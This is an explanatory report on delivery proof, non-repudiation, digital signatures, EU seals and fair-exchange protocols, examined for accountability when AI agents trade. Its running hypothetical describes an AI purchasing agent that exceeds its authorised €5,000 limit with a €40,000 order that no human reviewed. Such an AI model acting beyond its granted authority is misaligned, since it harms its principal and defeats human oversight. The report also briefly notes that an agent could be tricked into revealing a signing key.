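# Registered Delivery and Non-Repudiation Law as Models for Accountable AI Agent Communications

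## What must be proved about a message, and what AI agents change

Registered delivery and non-repudiation are two ways of collecting proof about a message before anyone disputes it. In registered delivery, a third party, traditionally the post office, carries the message and gives the sender evidence of posting, delivery, or both. Non-repudiation, a term from computer security, refers to evidence, usually cryptographic, that stops a party from credibly denying that it sent or received a message. Both were developed for messages that people wrote or at least approved. Companies now also let AI agents deal with suppliers and customers. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending orders, without a person approving each one. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal.

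Suppose a company called Alder tells its AI purchasing agent to buy 1,000 valves at €4 each and sets a limit of €5,000 per order. The agent instead orders 10,000 valves at that price from another company, Birch. The total is €40,000, eight times Alder's limit. Birch's AI sales agent accepts two seconds later, before any employee of either company has looked at the order.

If Alder refuses to pay, the two companies can argue about six different things, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for another:

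- Who sent the message? The order may have come from Alder's system or from an impostor.
- Did anyone alter it? Alder may suspect that somebody added a zero on the way.
- Did the sender have authority? Alder's agent had permission to spend €5,000 on an order and committed €40,000.
- Did the message arrive, and when? This matters for the order and again for Birch's acceptance.
- Whom does it bind? Lawyers call the step that answers this attribution: it treats an act, including a machine's act, as the act of a particular person.
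- How can a party challenge the answers? Somebody has to prove each disputed fact, with some record, to some standard.

On the facts given, Birch has the stronger argument on who sent the message, whether it was altered and whether it arrived. The real dispute is over authority and attribution, where the ordinary tools of proof help least.

### What a postal receipt settles

Paper registered post shows how narrow a proof of delivery can be. The EU's Postal Services Directive, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2008), defines a registered item as a service that provides a flat-rate guarantee against loss, theft or damage and gives the sender proof of the item's handing in "and/or of its delivery to the addressee". The definition does not mention the item's contents.

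German employers have found that even proof of arrival can fail. Anders writes in *The End of Registered Letterbox Delivery in Germany* that practitioners long considered letterbox registration, in which the carrier drops the letter in the box, a convenient, fairly cheap and legally safe way to deliver dismissal notices. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) weakened that confidence in *2 AZR 68/24* (2025). The employer in that case said that two of its staff had put a dismissal letter into an envelope and that one of them had posted it at 15:35 on 26 July 2022. The tracking page showed delivery on 28 July, but the employee denied receiving the letter.

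The employer bore the burden of proof, so it would lose if the evidence was inconclusive. Instead of calling the carrier as a witness, it relied on prima facie evidence, an inference that German courts draw when proven facts very probably lead to one result in the ordinary course of things. An opponent can defeat this inference by casting doubt on it, whereas a presumption stands until the opponent disproves the presumed fact. The court refused to draw the inference. The posting receipt proved only that the letter was posted, and letters can go missing after that. The tracking entry did not identify the carrier, the hour or the address, so an addressee who had received nothing would have had practically no way to rebut it. Deutsche Post keeps copies of its delivery records for 15 months, and the employer had let that period pass without requesting one.

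In a second case, which the same court decided on 7 May 2026, the employer did produce the delivery record and still lost. Knauthe's *Kein Zugangsnachweis mehr bei Einwurf-Einschreiben* (2026), a law firm's note on the ruling, explains why. Under the older procedure, the carrier peeled a label off the envelope just before dropping it in the box, stuck the label on a prepared record, and signed the record after the drop. The Federal Court of Justice accepted this in 2016 as prima facie evidence of arrival. Under the current procedure, the carrier scans the letter and signs electronically before putting it in the box, so the record documents at most a delivery that is about to happen. Knauthe concedes that the reasoning may be correct in doctrine but complains that it ignores how people send letters. The point may not be final, because the Federal Court of Justice has yet to rule on the digital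 procedure, as Soleos notes. Software can easily have the same defect, for example when a server logs "delivered" before it hands a message over.

A sender may also have to prove what the envelope contained. Bird & Bird report a 2022 case from the regional labour court of Thuringia in which a claimant could show that a letter had reached the defendant, but the defendant denied that it contained the payment claim in dispute. The court held that a blanket denial was not enough and that a recipient who admits getting a letter must explain what else was in it. If the recipient does so, for instance by producing a different letter, the sender must still prove the contents. Bird & Bird advise handing over important notices in person, before a witness who knows what the letter says.

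If Alder had posted its order on paper, a good delivery record would show that an envelope reached Birch, but not whether the sheet inside read 1,000 or 10,000, who at Alder wrote it, or whether that person was allowed to.

### Hashes, keys, certificates and time stamps

Cryptography works well for proving what a message contained. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint calculated from the data. Changing 1,000 to 10,000 in an order produces a different hash, and with a sound hash function, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same hash.

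To sign the order, Alder needs two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to anyone who asks. Alder's system uses the private key to compute a digital signature from the order's hash. Birch's system hashes the order it received and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. A successful check establishes that the order has not changed since signing and that the matching private key made the signature. A zero added in transit would make the check fail, so if the check succeeds, the zero was already in the order when Alder's key signed it.

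A certificate connects the key to Alder, which the arithmetic alone cannot do. It is a digitally signed statement in which a certification authority attests that a given public key belongs to a named person or company. A time stamp is a similar statement in which a third party signs the hash together with the date and time, showing that the data existed by then. The reliability of both depends on how carefully the third party works. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), a column in a Canadian legal magazine, raises the question of how thoroughly the authority checked the applicant's identity. It adds that the key is usually protected by a user name and password, which are much easier to defeat than the mathematics. Signature law separately determines what legal effect a valid signature has.

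### Two meanings of non-repudiation

Engineers say that a signature of this kind provides non-repudiation, a term some lawyers have disliked for a quarter of a century. In *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (2000), McCullagh, a lawyer, and Caelli, a computer scientist, argued that the two professions meant incompatible things by the term and that legislators were confusing the two meanings.

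In engineering, non-repudiation refers to a service that produces evidence. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), covers the generation, transfer, storage, retrieval and verification of evidence about a claimed event, but excludes the arbitration of disputes. A draft ISO guideline that McCullagh and Caelli quote distinguishes proof of submission (a delivery authority accepted the message), proof of transport (the authority gave it to the intended recipient), proof of receipt (the recipient got it) and proof of knowledge (the recipient recognised its content). In this scheme, a postal clerk's receipt is proof of submission, and the carrier's record is an attempt at proof of transport. Registered post has no counterpart to proof of knowledge.

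Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference document for internet engineers, distinguishes two kinds of non-repudiation that many product brochures confuse. "Technical non-repudiation" is the assurance that if a public key validates a signature, the corresponding private key made it. "Legal non-repudiation" is how well someone can establish who possessed or controlled that private key. Shirey adds that a non-repudiation service provides evidence for a third party to examine if someone repudiates a communication, but does not prevent them from repudiating it.

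Lawyers give non-repudiation a wider meaning still. A person can always deny a signature or its legal consequences, and a court then weighs the denial. The signature may be forged, or it may be genuine but obtained through fraud, undue influence or unconscionable conduct. Slaw lists further grounds that checking a signature cannot rule out: the signer was under age, drunk or under duress, made a mistake of fact, or never intended the legal consequences; or another law invalidates the document. On this view, non-repudiation is a court's conclusion at the end of a case, so system designers cannot build it in beforehand.

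Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. McCullagh and Caelli point out that the party relying on a disputed ink signature must prove it genuine. Applying the technical meaning of non-repudiation in law either shifts that burden to the alleged signer or removes the right to deny the signature. Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 adopted a version of this by presuming that the person named in the certificate intended to be bound by the document. Critics objected that ordinary users could not tell whether their computers were secure, and the state later replaced the statute with a more flexible one.

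McCullagh and Caelli's deeper complaint was that signatures are checked only after the event. The traditional safeguard on paper was a witness who watched the signing. A digital signature has no such witness, and malicious code can copy a private key without its owner noticing. They concluded that the burden could be allocated fairly only if people signed on independently evaluated, trusted computer systems, because otherwise neither side could produce the evidence it needed. That was a reasonable answer to stolen keys, but it would do little for Alder. The error arose when the agent composed the order for 10,000 valves, and a perfectly secure device would still have signed that order as received.

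### What AI agents change

An AI agent can sign with a private key as easily as a person can, and the signature can be verified in the usual way. The difficulty comes from the older law's assumptions about the signer.

No AI system has legal personhood so far, according to Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) in *Law at the Speed of AI*, which proposes registering agents and binding them to legal instruments. Alder's agent therefore cannot owe Birch €40,000, and Birch gains nothing by suing it. The law can cope with actors who are not fully answerable for themselves, such as children and companies, but Blycha and colleagues argue that it does so by relying on human supervision, since a parent can keep up with a child and each act of a company passes through some human being. Neither is true of software that acts at machine speed. In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 anticipated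 part of this problem. Baker McKenzie explain that it defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means that acts wholly or partly without an individual's review at the time. The Act protects contracts that such agents form, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. It leaves the hard question, whether the action is attributable to that person, to the rules on attribution.

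Agents also run in many copies. Alder might operate dozens of instances of its purchasing agent behind a single company key, and the signature on the valve order would be the same whichever one sent it. Blycha and colleagues add that an agent can create further agents, some for a single task and some that persist, and that the responsible person may not know they exist. Identifying the agent and the person responsible for it is therefore a separate problem from verifying the signature.

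The volume matters because it removes the chance for somebody to notice a mistake. A clerk typing an order for ten times the usual quantity may pause over it, and so may the clerk who receives it. The exchange between Alder and Birch took two seconds and involved no clerk. An agent that repeated the same mistake every two seconds would place 1,800 orders in an hour, worth €72 million in total, each with a valid signature.

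The least familiar change is the authentic message that nobody intended. Suppose Alder's order passes every test: the hash matches, the certificate is current, the time stamp is right, and nobody has stolen the key. Alder's only complaint is that it did not want 10,000 valves. People make such mistakes too, but a court can ask a human signer what she thought she was signing. Most of the grounds on the lawyers' list (drunkenness, duress, youth) describe people and have no obvious application to software. Alder could still plead mistake, but it is unclear whose mistake it would be. The people at Alder gave a correct instruction, and the program that departed from it has no intention that the law recognises. The best evidence of what Alder wanted is the instruction itself (1,000 valves, €4 and €5,000), which is stored in Alder's own systems.

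Blycha and colleagues describe a payment between two agents, Alice and Bob, one working for a bank and the other for its corporate customer. Access keys and tokens establish that each agent may connect to the other's systems and define what it can technically do there. But the companies keep their credit agreement, and the document that sets out which instructions Bob may give, on paper and in separate systems, so neither agent can consult them during the transaction. A valid credential therefore proves that an agent has access, but not that it has legal authority.

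Commentators disagree about how large a gap this leaves. Baker McKenzie expect American courts and regulators to look generally to the people and companies behind an agent, using the existing law of agency, contract and tort, though they call the law unsettled. Blycha and colleagues think existing processes are too slow and too detached from the systems involved to give usable answers. Their view calls for some caution because they are promoting an architecture, but part of their evidence comes from parties with no stake in it. Anthropic, a developer of AI agents, warned investors in its November 2026 registration statement that it is unclear when an agent's actions create binding obligations for the user or the deploying company. Some banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley said this is because there are no agreed standards for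 how a bank verifies an agent, what the customer authorised it to do, or who is liable when it goes wrong.

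## Digital signatures and seals: tying a message to a key holder

RSA is a digital signature method first published in 1977 and still widely used. It works the same way with small numbers as with large ones, so a toy version of Alder's order can show every step.

### Signing and checking with small numbers

Alder multiplies two prime numbers, 61 and 53, to get n = 3233. It publishes n and the exponent 17 as its public key and keeps the exponent 2753 private. The product of the exponents, 17 × 2753 = 46,801, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3,120 (60 × 52, each prime less one). Because of this, either exponent reverses the other. Suppose someone raises a number below 3233 to one exponent and takes the remainder after dividing by 3233 (written "mod 3233"). Doing the same to the result with the other exponent gives back the original number.

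1. Alder's system hashes the order. Suppose the hash, also called the digest, is 65.
2. It computes 65^2753 mod 3233 = 588 and sends 588 along with the order as the signature.
3. Birch's system computes 588^17 mod 3233. Squaring 588 four times, and keeping the remainder each time, gives 3046, 2639, 439 and 1974. Multiplying 1974 by 588 then gives 65.
4. Birch's system hashes the order it received. If that digest is also 65, the signature is valid.

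If somebody changes the order on the way and its digest becomes 66, the calculation in step 3 still returns 65, so the check fails. Guessing a new signature, such as 589, does not help, because the calculation then returns 2838 instead of 66.

A key this small gives no protection. Anyone can find that 3233 is 61 × 53, work out 3,120, and use that and the public 17 to calculate the private 2753. A forger can also succeed without the private key, because there are only 3,233 possible digests. After trying a few thousand small changes of wording, the forger will probably find another order with the digest 65, and the old signature will fit it. Real systems commonly use a hash with 2^256 possible values and an n of at least 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. Nobody has publicly shown how to factor an n that large. Real systems also pad the digest before signing, because otherwise a forger can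 choose a signature first and use the public key to calculate the digest it fits. For example, 589 is a valid signature for the digest 2838, so a forger could use it if they found a message with that digest.

The safe key size changes over time. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, found easier ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Stone (2026) reports in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* that the agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces the warning to unpublished results at OpenAI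 and Anthropic. The US National Security Agency now advises moving immediately to post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

Those methods can have flaws too. In *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, the commentator David G.W. Birch (2026) describes how an Anthropic model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that human experts had reviewed for two years. For the smallest test version, finding a secret key now takes roughly 2^38 operations, down from 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the American standards process.

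Once a signature algorithm is broken, even contracts signed earlier are open to doubt. A forger can produce an order dated 2026 with a valid signature, and Alder can plausibly claim that a genuine order is such a forgery. Birch's best protection is independent proof that the signature existed before the algorithm was broken.

### Certificates, expiry and revocation

The calculation shows which key signed the order, but Birch needs a certificate to connect that key to Alder. The EU's rules are in the eIDAS Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), amended in 2024. A qualified certificate for a company must contain the company's name and any registration number, its public key, the certificate's start and end dates, a unique code, and the issuer's signature or seal. It must also include the location for checking whether the certificate is still valid. "Qualified" means that the issuer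 undergoes regular audits and official supervision.

Besides step 3, Birch's system must therefore check the issuer's signature on the certificate, using a public key it already trusts. EU member states publish machine-readable lists of qualified providers for this purpose. Birch's system then compares the dates and queries the issuer's status service to find out whether the certificate is still good.

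A certificate expires on a planned date, which limits how long anyone relies on one key. Revocation ends it early, for example after the key is stolen. A revoked qualified certificate permanently loses its validity from that moment, although national law may also allow temporary suspension. Neither expiry nor revocation invalidates earlier signatures, because the legal test is whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. A thief can therefore set a computer's clock back to make a new signature appear to predate the revocation, so the signer's own date is weak evidence.

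Revocation also takes time. Under the European Union's original 2014 text, a provider must publish a revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request, and the revocation takes effect on publication. A thief who had Alder's key and sent one order every two seconds could send 43,200 orders in that day with a certificate that still checked as valid.

### DigiNotar and ROCA

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, and from 10 July used its systems to create certificates for other people's websites. One covered all of Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it could find, and did not tell the public. It missed the Google certificate, which attackers used to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The fraud became public in late August after an Iranian user reported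 a browser warning. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted at least 531 fraudulent certificates. The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's operations on 3 September, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September.

Revocation had failed because an authority can revoke only the certificates it knows about. DigiNotar's records were incomplete, and its status service returned "good" for any serial number that was not on the revoked list. An impostor with a false certificate in Alder's name would have passed all of Birch's checks. Web browsers have since added a safeguard. Chrome, for example, has required new website certificates to appear in public logs since 2018, so the real owner can spot one it never requested. The eIDAS conditions for a qualified seal certificate do not include such a log.

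The other well-known failure was in key generation. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a software library in Infineon's chips generated RSA primes by a shortcut that left a recognisable pattern. The chips had passed formal security certification. The flaw, known as ROCA, let an attacker tell from a public key alone whether it was vulnerable, and then use the pattern to factor n. The researchers put the cost at $40 to $80 of rented computing for a 1024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2048-bit key.

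Estonia's national identity card, which people use to sign contracts and to vote, contained such a chip. The researchers informed the Estonian authorities on 30 August 2017, and about 750,000 cards issued since October 2014 were affected. The state suspended the certificates on 3 November and let holders replace their keys with ones based on a different method. Officials knew of no misuse. But for three years a valid signature from one of these cards was weaker evidence than anyone thought, because a stranger with enough money could have forged it without touching the card.

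### The European ladder

European law ranks these instruments and gives more legal weight to the ones with stricter controls.

| Instrument | Main conditions | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature, often called "simple" | Electronic data that a person attaches to other data and uses to sign | A court may not refuse it legal effect or admissibility solely because it is electronic or not qualified (Article 25(1)) |
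| Advanced signature | Unique link to the signatory; identifies the signatory; key that the signatory can, with high confidence, use under sole control; later changes detectable (Article 26) | The same as for a simple signature |
| Qualified signature | Advanced signature from a certified device, with a qualified certificate | Equivalent to a handwritten signature (Article 25(2)) |
| Electronic seal | Data that ensure the origin and integrity of other data; the creator is an organisation | The same protection against refusal (Article 35(1)) |
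| Qualified seal | Advanced seal from a certified device, with a qualified certificate | Presumption that the data are intact and their origin is correct (Article 35(2)) |
| Electronic time stamp | Data that tie other data to a particular time | The same protection against refusal (Article 41(1)) |
| Qualified time stamp | Accurate time source; the provider's signature or seal, or an equivalent | Presumption that the date and time are accurate and the data intact (Article 41(2)) |

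Article 25 gives an advanced signature the same minimum protection as a name typed under an email, although the advanced signature is much harder to forge and therefore better evidence. National law decides what further effect each has. At the top level, a qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, which varies by country, whereas a qualified seal creates a presumption that the other side must disprove.

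The Regulation leaves it to other law to determine whether a contract has been concluded and is valid. In most European countries, an ordinary sale of goods needs no signature, so a seal on the valve order would be useful evidence for Birch but would not be required.

### The American approach

American law has no such hierarchy. The federal E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2023), prevents courts from denying legal effect to a signature or contract solely because it is electronic. The Act, as published on GovInfo, defines an electronic signature as any electronic "sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to a record or associates with it, intending to sign.

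State law uses almost the same definition. Every state except New York has enacted a version of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model law published by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1999. According to its official comments, a voice on an answering machine, a name in an email or a click on "I agree" can be a signature if the person intends it as one. The comments also describe a case where someone uses a private key only to gain access to a system, without meaning to sign anything. The result is not a legal signature, even if it is cryptographically perfect.

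UETA creates no presumption in favour of security procedures. A party may show "in any manner" that a record was another person's act, and the strength of the cryptography affects only how convincing the evidence is. Federal law lets a state adopt UETA or set different rules, but those rules must not favour a specific technology, except in the state's own purchasing. Utah's 1995 presumption for digital signatures would fail that test.

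Checking a signature can still have legal consequences under UETA. Suppose Alder and Birch had agreed to use digital signatures to detect changes, somebody had added a zero to Alder's order in transit, and Birch's system had skipped the check. Alder could avoid the altered order. In the actual case, nothing changed in transit, so the general law of mistake would apply.

The European system saves Birch some work in court if Alder paid for a qualified seal beforehand. Under the American rules, Birch can use whatever evidence it has but must persuade the court with it.

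### What the signer sees and what the key signs

A private key signs a digest, which no person can read, so the signer has to trust software to display the right document. On 21 February 2025 thieves exploited that trust to take about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the web interface that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The screen showed a routine transaction, but the staff's genuine signatures were on data that handed over control of the wallet.

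EU law covers only part of the problem. A certified signing device must not alter the data to be signed or prevent the signer from seeing them before signing. But the law's recitals limit certification to the hardware and system software that protect the key, and exclude the application that prepares and displays the document. Certification would therefore not cover the application that misled Bybit's staff.

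An AI agent may not use a display at all. A purchase order often contains a page for people to read and a set of data fields for software. If the page shows 1,000 and the field contains 10,000, one signature can still cover both. A human signer would look at the page, while Birch's sales agent might act on the field. Alder can reduce this risk by generating the page from the fields, or by sending only the fields.

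### A signature or a seal for an agent?

Under eIDAS a signatory is a natural person, so neither Alder nor its agent can be one. Identigate's *AI Agent Signing Authority* (2026), a vendor's commentary, wrongly describes the signatory under EU law as "a legal or natural person". Alder could let its agent use the purchasing manager's personal key, but an advanced signature needs a key that the manager can keep under sole control, which is hard when software signs without the manager's involvement. The signature would also name the manager as the signer of an order the manager never saw.

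A seal fits better because its creator is a legal person and the key need only be under the organisation's "control", without the word "sole". The recitals expressly mention seals on a company's software code and servers. Companies already seal invoices and certificates automatically, and an agent's order can go through the same system. Alder should keep the key in separate hardware or with a qualified provider and let the agent only request seals, because an agent that holds the key might be tricked into revealing it.

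Advisers differ on whether a seal suits contracts. *Qualified electronic seal*, a guide by the vendor Openapi, recommends a legal representative's signature for contracts and other documents that need an individual's commitment, and a seal for standardised, automated documents. *Security guidelines on the appropriate use of qualified electronic seals* (2016), by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, includes a section on sealing a contract. The two are compatible for a routine purchase. Where the law requires a signature, however, a seal is a risky substitute, because the recitals allow an authorised representative's qualified signature in place of a required seal but do not provide for the reverse.

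Official guidance on sealing by AI agents is hard to find. Rules the European Union (2026) published in February cover the formats and validation of advanced signatures and seals in public services, not sealing by AI agents. PKI Atlas' *eIDAS and ETSI EN 319*, an anonymous technical guide, describes fully qualified signatures as excessive for most agent output and suggests the advanced level, in some cases with a qualified time stamp. The advanced level is sensible for routine logs, but if Birch used it for a €40,000 order, Birch would lose the presumption of origin, the main legal advantage of a qualified seal.

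### What Alder's seal would prove

If the valve order carries Alder's qualified seal and a qualified time stamp, a court in the EU would presume that the order came from Alder, that the figure of 10,000 is unaltered, and that the order existed at the stated time. Alder could try to prove that a thief had used its key or that the provider had given a certificate to an impostor. But if Alder explained that its own agent had made a mistake, which is what happened, it would confirm that the order came from Alder.

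A seal identifies the organisation but not the person who applied it, as the Italian digital agency AgID explains in a passage that Openapi quotes. Alder's seal would therefore not show that anyone there had approved the order. The provider must be able to identify the human representative of the company that receives the certificate, but that person may have had no part in the valve order.

The seal also would not show which software was running. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out that somebody could register an agent under a valid identity, build a good reputation, and then secretly replace the underlying model. The key stays the same, so the signatures still verify. They propose combining the key with a fingerprint of the model and ongoing tests of its behaviour. This might help Alder find out what went wrong, but Birch's claim is against Alder,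 whichever model wrote the order.

The €5,000 limit does not appear in the order, so the seal proves nothing about it. Proving the limit would require a separate signed statement of the agent's authority. The seal also does not prove that the order reached Birch or that Birch accepted it. To prove acceptance, Alder would need Birch's seal on a reply that identifies the order, for example by its hash.

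## Exchange protocols: how a sender gets a receipt that cannot be denied

Alder's signature proves to Birch where the order came from, but Alder has no proof that Birch received it. Alder can ask for a signed receipt, but then one company has to go first. If Birch reads the order before signing, it can wait to see whether valve prices rise above €4 and deny receiving the order if they do. If Birch signs before reading, Alder can keep the receipt and withhold the order. An exchange protocol is a fixed sequence of messages meant to ensure that neither company gains by stopping early.

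In *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (1985), Even, Goldreich and Lempel already expected pairs of computers to sign contracts with each other. They also wanted the receipt to certify the contents of the message, which a postal receipt does not do.

### Four kinds of evidence

Onieva, Zhou and Lopez, in *Multi-Party Non-Repudiation*, a survey of the field, distinguish four kinds of evidence by who makes it and who keeps it:

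- Evidence of origin shows that the sender sent the message. The sender makes it and the recipient keeps it.
- Evidence of receipt shows that the recipient got the message. The recipient makes it and the sender keeps it.
- Evidence of submission shows that the sender handed the message to a delivery service. The service makes it and the sender keeps it.
- Evidence of delivery shows that the service passed the message to the recipient. Again the service makes it and the sender keeps it.

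The ISO/IEC 13888 standard allows two technical forms of evidence. One is the digital signature, which anyone can check. The other is the "secure envelope", which a third party produces with a secret key that only it holds, so a court would need that party's help to check it. Either form should identify both parties, the message or its hash, and the time.

An exchange is fair if each side ends up with what it expected or neither side gets anything useful. In *Fairness in Electronic Commerce*, Asokan (1998) distinguished strong fairness, which a protocol guarantees while it runs, from weak fairness, which leaves the injured party with enough evidence to put things right in a later dispute. Weak fairness offers limited protection because, as Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange*, lawsuits are expensive and uncertain, and in most countries it was unclear what a court would accept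 as proof that a party had followed the protocol.

### The Zhou-Gollmann protocol

*A fair non-repudiation protocol* (Zhou and Gollmann, 1996) solves the problem of who goes first by splitting the message into an encrypted text and the key that decrypts it. Birch signs for the encrypted text while it is still unreadable. A third party that both companies trust then makes the key available to both.

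1. Alder chooses a key and a random label for this exchange. It encrypts the order and sends Birch the encrypted text and the label, with a signature covering both and Birch's name. The signature is Birch's evidence of origin.
2. Birch checks the signature and returns its own signature on Alder's name, the label and the encrypted text. This is Alder's evidence of receipt.
3. Alder sends the key and the label to the third party, with a signature.
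4. The third party checks that signature, signs a confirmation that names both companies, the label and the key, and posts it in a public directory. Birch fetches it and decrypts the order.
5. Alder fetches the same confirmation and files it with Birch's receipt.

Steps 4 and 5 can happen in either order. If the run breaks off, the two companies are left with the following:

| Last completed step | What Alder can prove | What Birch can prove | Can Birch read the order? |
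|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Encrypted order sent | Nothing | Alder sent an unreadable text | No |
| 2. Receipt returned | Birch received an unreadable text | Alder sent an unreadable text | No |
| 3. Key lodged and posted | Birch could read the order, once Alder fetches the confirmation | Alder sent the order, once Birch fetches the confirmation | Yes, once it fetches the key |
| 4. Birch fetches the confirmation | The same as after step 3 | Alder sent the order | Yes |
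| 5. Alder fetches the confirmation | Birch received the text and could read it | Alder sent the order | Yes |

If Birch later denies receiving the order, Alder gives a judge the order, the encrypted text, the key, the label, Birch's receipt and the third party's confirmation. The judge checks both signatures and then decrypts the text to see whether it yields the order, according to Kim, Park and Baek's *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*. Lodging a wrong key would not help Alder, because the text would decrypt to nonsense for the judge too.

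Birch's receipt has to cover the encrypted text as well as the label. Otherwise Alder could attach the receipt to a different text with the same label. The text is easy to leave out by mistake. The diagram in Bella and Paulson's *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol* omits it from the receipt, although the version they verified includes it.

Bella and Paulson verified the protocol using Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Their model allows any number of participants, who can run several exchanges at once and quit at any point. They proved, for example, that if Alder holds the confirmation, Birch can fetch it too and has already received Alder's evidence of origin. Their results hold even against a spy who forges messages and uses stolen keys, as long as the third party is honest and the spy has not stolen the key used for the disputed signature.

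Alder's proof is still a little weaker than Birch's, because it shows that Birch had the encrypted text and could have fetched the key, but not that Birch fetched it. According to Bella and Paulson, Zhou and Gollmann answer that Birch will want the confirmation because it cannot win a dispute with Alder without it. That reason holds when Birch wants to enforce the order, but not when the message is a cancellation that Birch would rather not have received. It is then a legal question whether having the chance to read a message counts as receiving it.

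The protocol also lets Alder control the timing, because after step 2 Alder holds Birch's receipt and can lodge the key whenever it likes, for instance only if €4 turns out to be a good price. Kim and colleagues note that Birch would have to store the encrypted text indefinitely. If Birch deleted it and Alder lodged the key a year later, Alder would have complete proof that Birch had received an order it could no longer read.

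A deadline for the whole exchange does not fully solve this, because Alder could lodge the key at the last moment and disrupt Birch's connection until the directory entry expired. Kim and colleagues therefore let Birch write an earlier deadline into its receipt. If Birch's deadline is noon and the entry stays up until 18:00, Birch has at least six hours to fetch any key that makes the receipt valid. The judge must compare these deadlines with the time on the confirmation, so all three parties need synchronised clocks.

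### Why two parties cannot do it alone

The third party costs money and can fail, so doing without it would be convenient. But in 1980 Even and Yacobi proved that without one, no deterministic protocol, meaning one that makes no random choices, can guarantee a fair exchange between two parties who distrust each other.

Pagnia and colleagues give a short version of the proof, by contradiction. Suppose a fair protocol exists and Alder first has enough information to produce Birch's receipt after round n. Birch does not trust Alder, so it will take part in round n only if it got the order in an earlier round. But then Birch could have kept the order and stopped before round n, leaving Alder without a receipt, so the protocol is not fair.

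Even and colleagues state that the result covers only protocols in which a single message takes a party from knowing nothing about the other's signature to being able to compute all of it. Their own protocol avoids this by having the two sides, after some preparatory steps, take turns revealing secrets one bit at a time, so that both get closer to the other's signature at about the same rate. If Birch stops just after receiving a bit, Alder needs about twice as much computation as Birch to find the rest.

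Gradual exchange works only if the two sides have roughly equal computing power. Suppose Birch has a thousand times as much as Alder and stops the exchange when it needs one more hour of computation. Alder would then need about 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks. *Some Remarks on a Fair Exchange Protocol* (Zhou, Deng and Bao, 2000) dismisses it as too cumbersome in practice because it takes so many messages.

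Most later work therefore accepts a third party and tries to reduce its role. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* (Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues, 1990) had already limited it to a judge who acts only if someone cheats, and its protocol stays fair even when one side has far more computing power. But the third party must still be trustworthy and available. Pagnia and colleagues conjecture, without a formal proof, that an available third party must at least keep its records through a crash and eventually answer every request.

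### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

Optimistic protocols assume that most exchanges go smoothly. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, describes a protocol in which a party, before handing over a signature, sends a copy that only a third party can decrypt, with a mathematical proof that the copy contains the promised signature. If the sender then cheats or crashes, the other party can take the copy to the third party and obtain the signature. Either side can do this without waiting for a time-out, so neither can keep the other waiting indefinitely.

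The same three designed a version for certified mail, which Zhou, Deng and Bao describe. A normal run takes four messages, and none of them goes to the third party:

1. Alder sends the order in a form that only the third party can decrypt, adds the order's hash, and signs the whole message.
2. Birch signs an incomplete receipt, which contains the hash of a secret number.
3. Alder sends the readable order.
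4. Birch reveals the secret number, which completes the receipt.

If Birch reads the order and skips step 4, Alder shows the third party the earlier messages and gets an affidavit that serves as a receipt. If Alder skips step 3, Birch gives the third party its secret number and gets the order. If Birch never answers the first message, Alder can ask the third party to abort the run, and the third party will then refuse to complete it for either side.

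Zhou and colleagues found a flaw in the abort procedure. Birch could get the order by taking Alder's first message straight to the third party, together with a reply it had never sent to Alder. When Alder then tried to abort, the third party would tell it to ask for an affidavit instead. Alder needed Birch's reply to get the affidavit, so it would be left without a receipt. Zhou and colleagues fixed this by having the third party give Alder its copy of the reply and the secret number.

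In *Efficient non-repudiation protocol*, Zhou and Gollmann (1997) revised their design so that it, too, uses the third party only when somebody fails to get the expected evidence. Under the 1996 protocol, an AI agent that sends 1,800 orders an hour would lodge 1,800 keys an hour, and all trading would stop whenever the third party was offline. However, an optimistic run that goes well leaves no independent record of when it took place. If the time matters, Alder and Birch should add a time stamp from a trust service provider.

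### Replacing the third party with chance

Markowitch and Roggeman's 1999 protocol uses no third party but leaves a small risk of cheating. The developers of PRISM, a program for analysing systems that involve chance, have published a model of it. Birch asks for the order, and Alder sends a random number of messages, one at a time. Birch must acknowledge each one within a short time limit, or Alder stops. Birch can read the order only after the last message, and Birch's acknowledgement of that message is the receipt. To cheat, Birch has to guess which message is the last and not acknowledge it.

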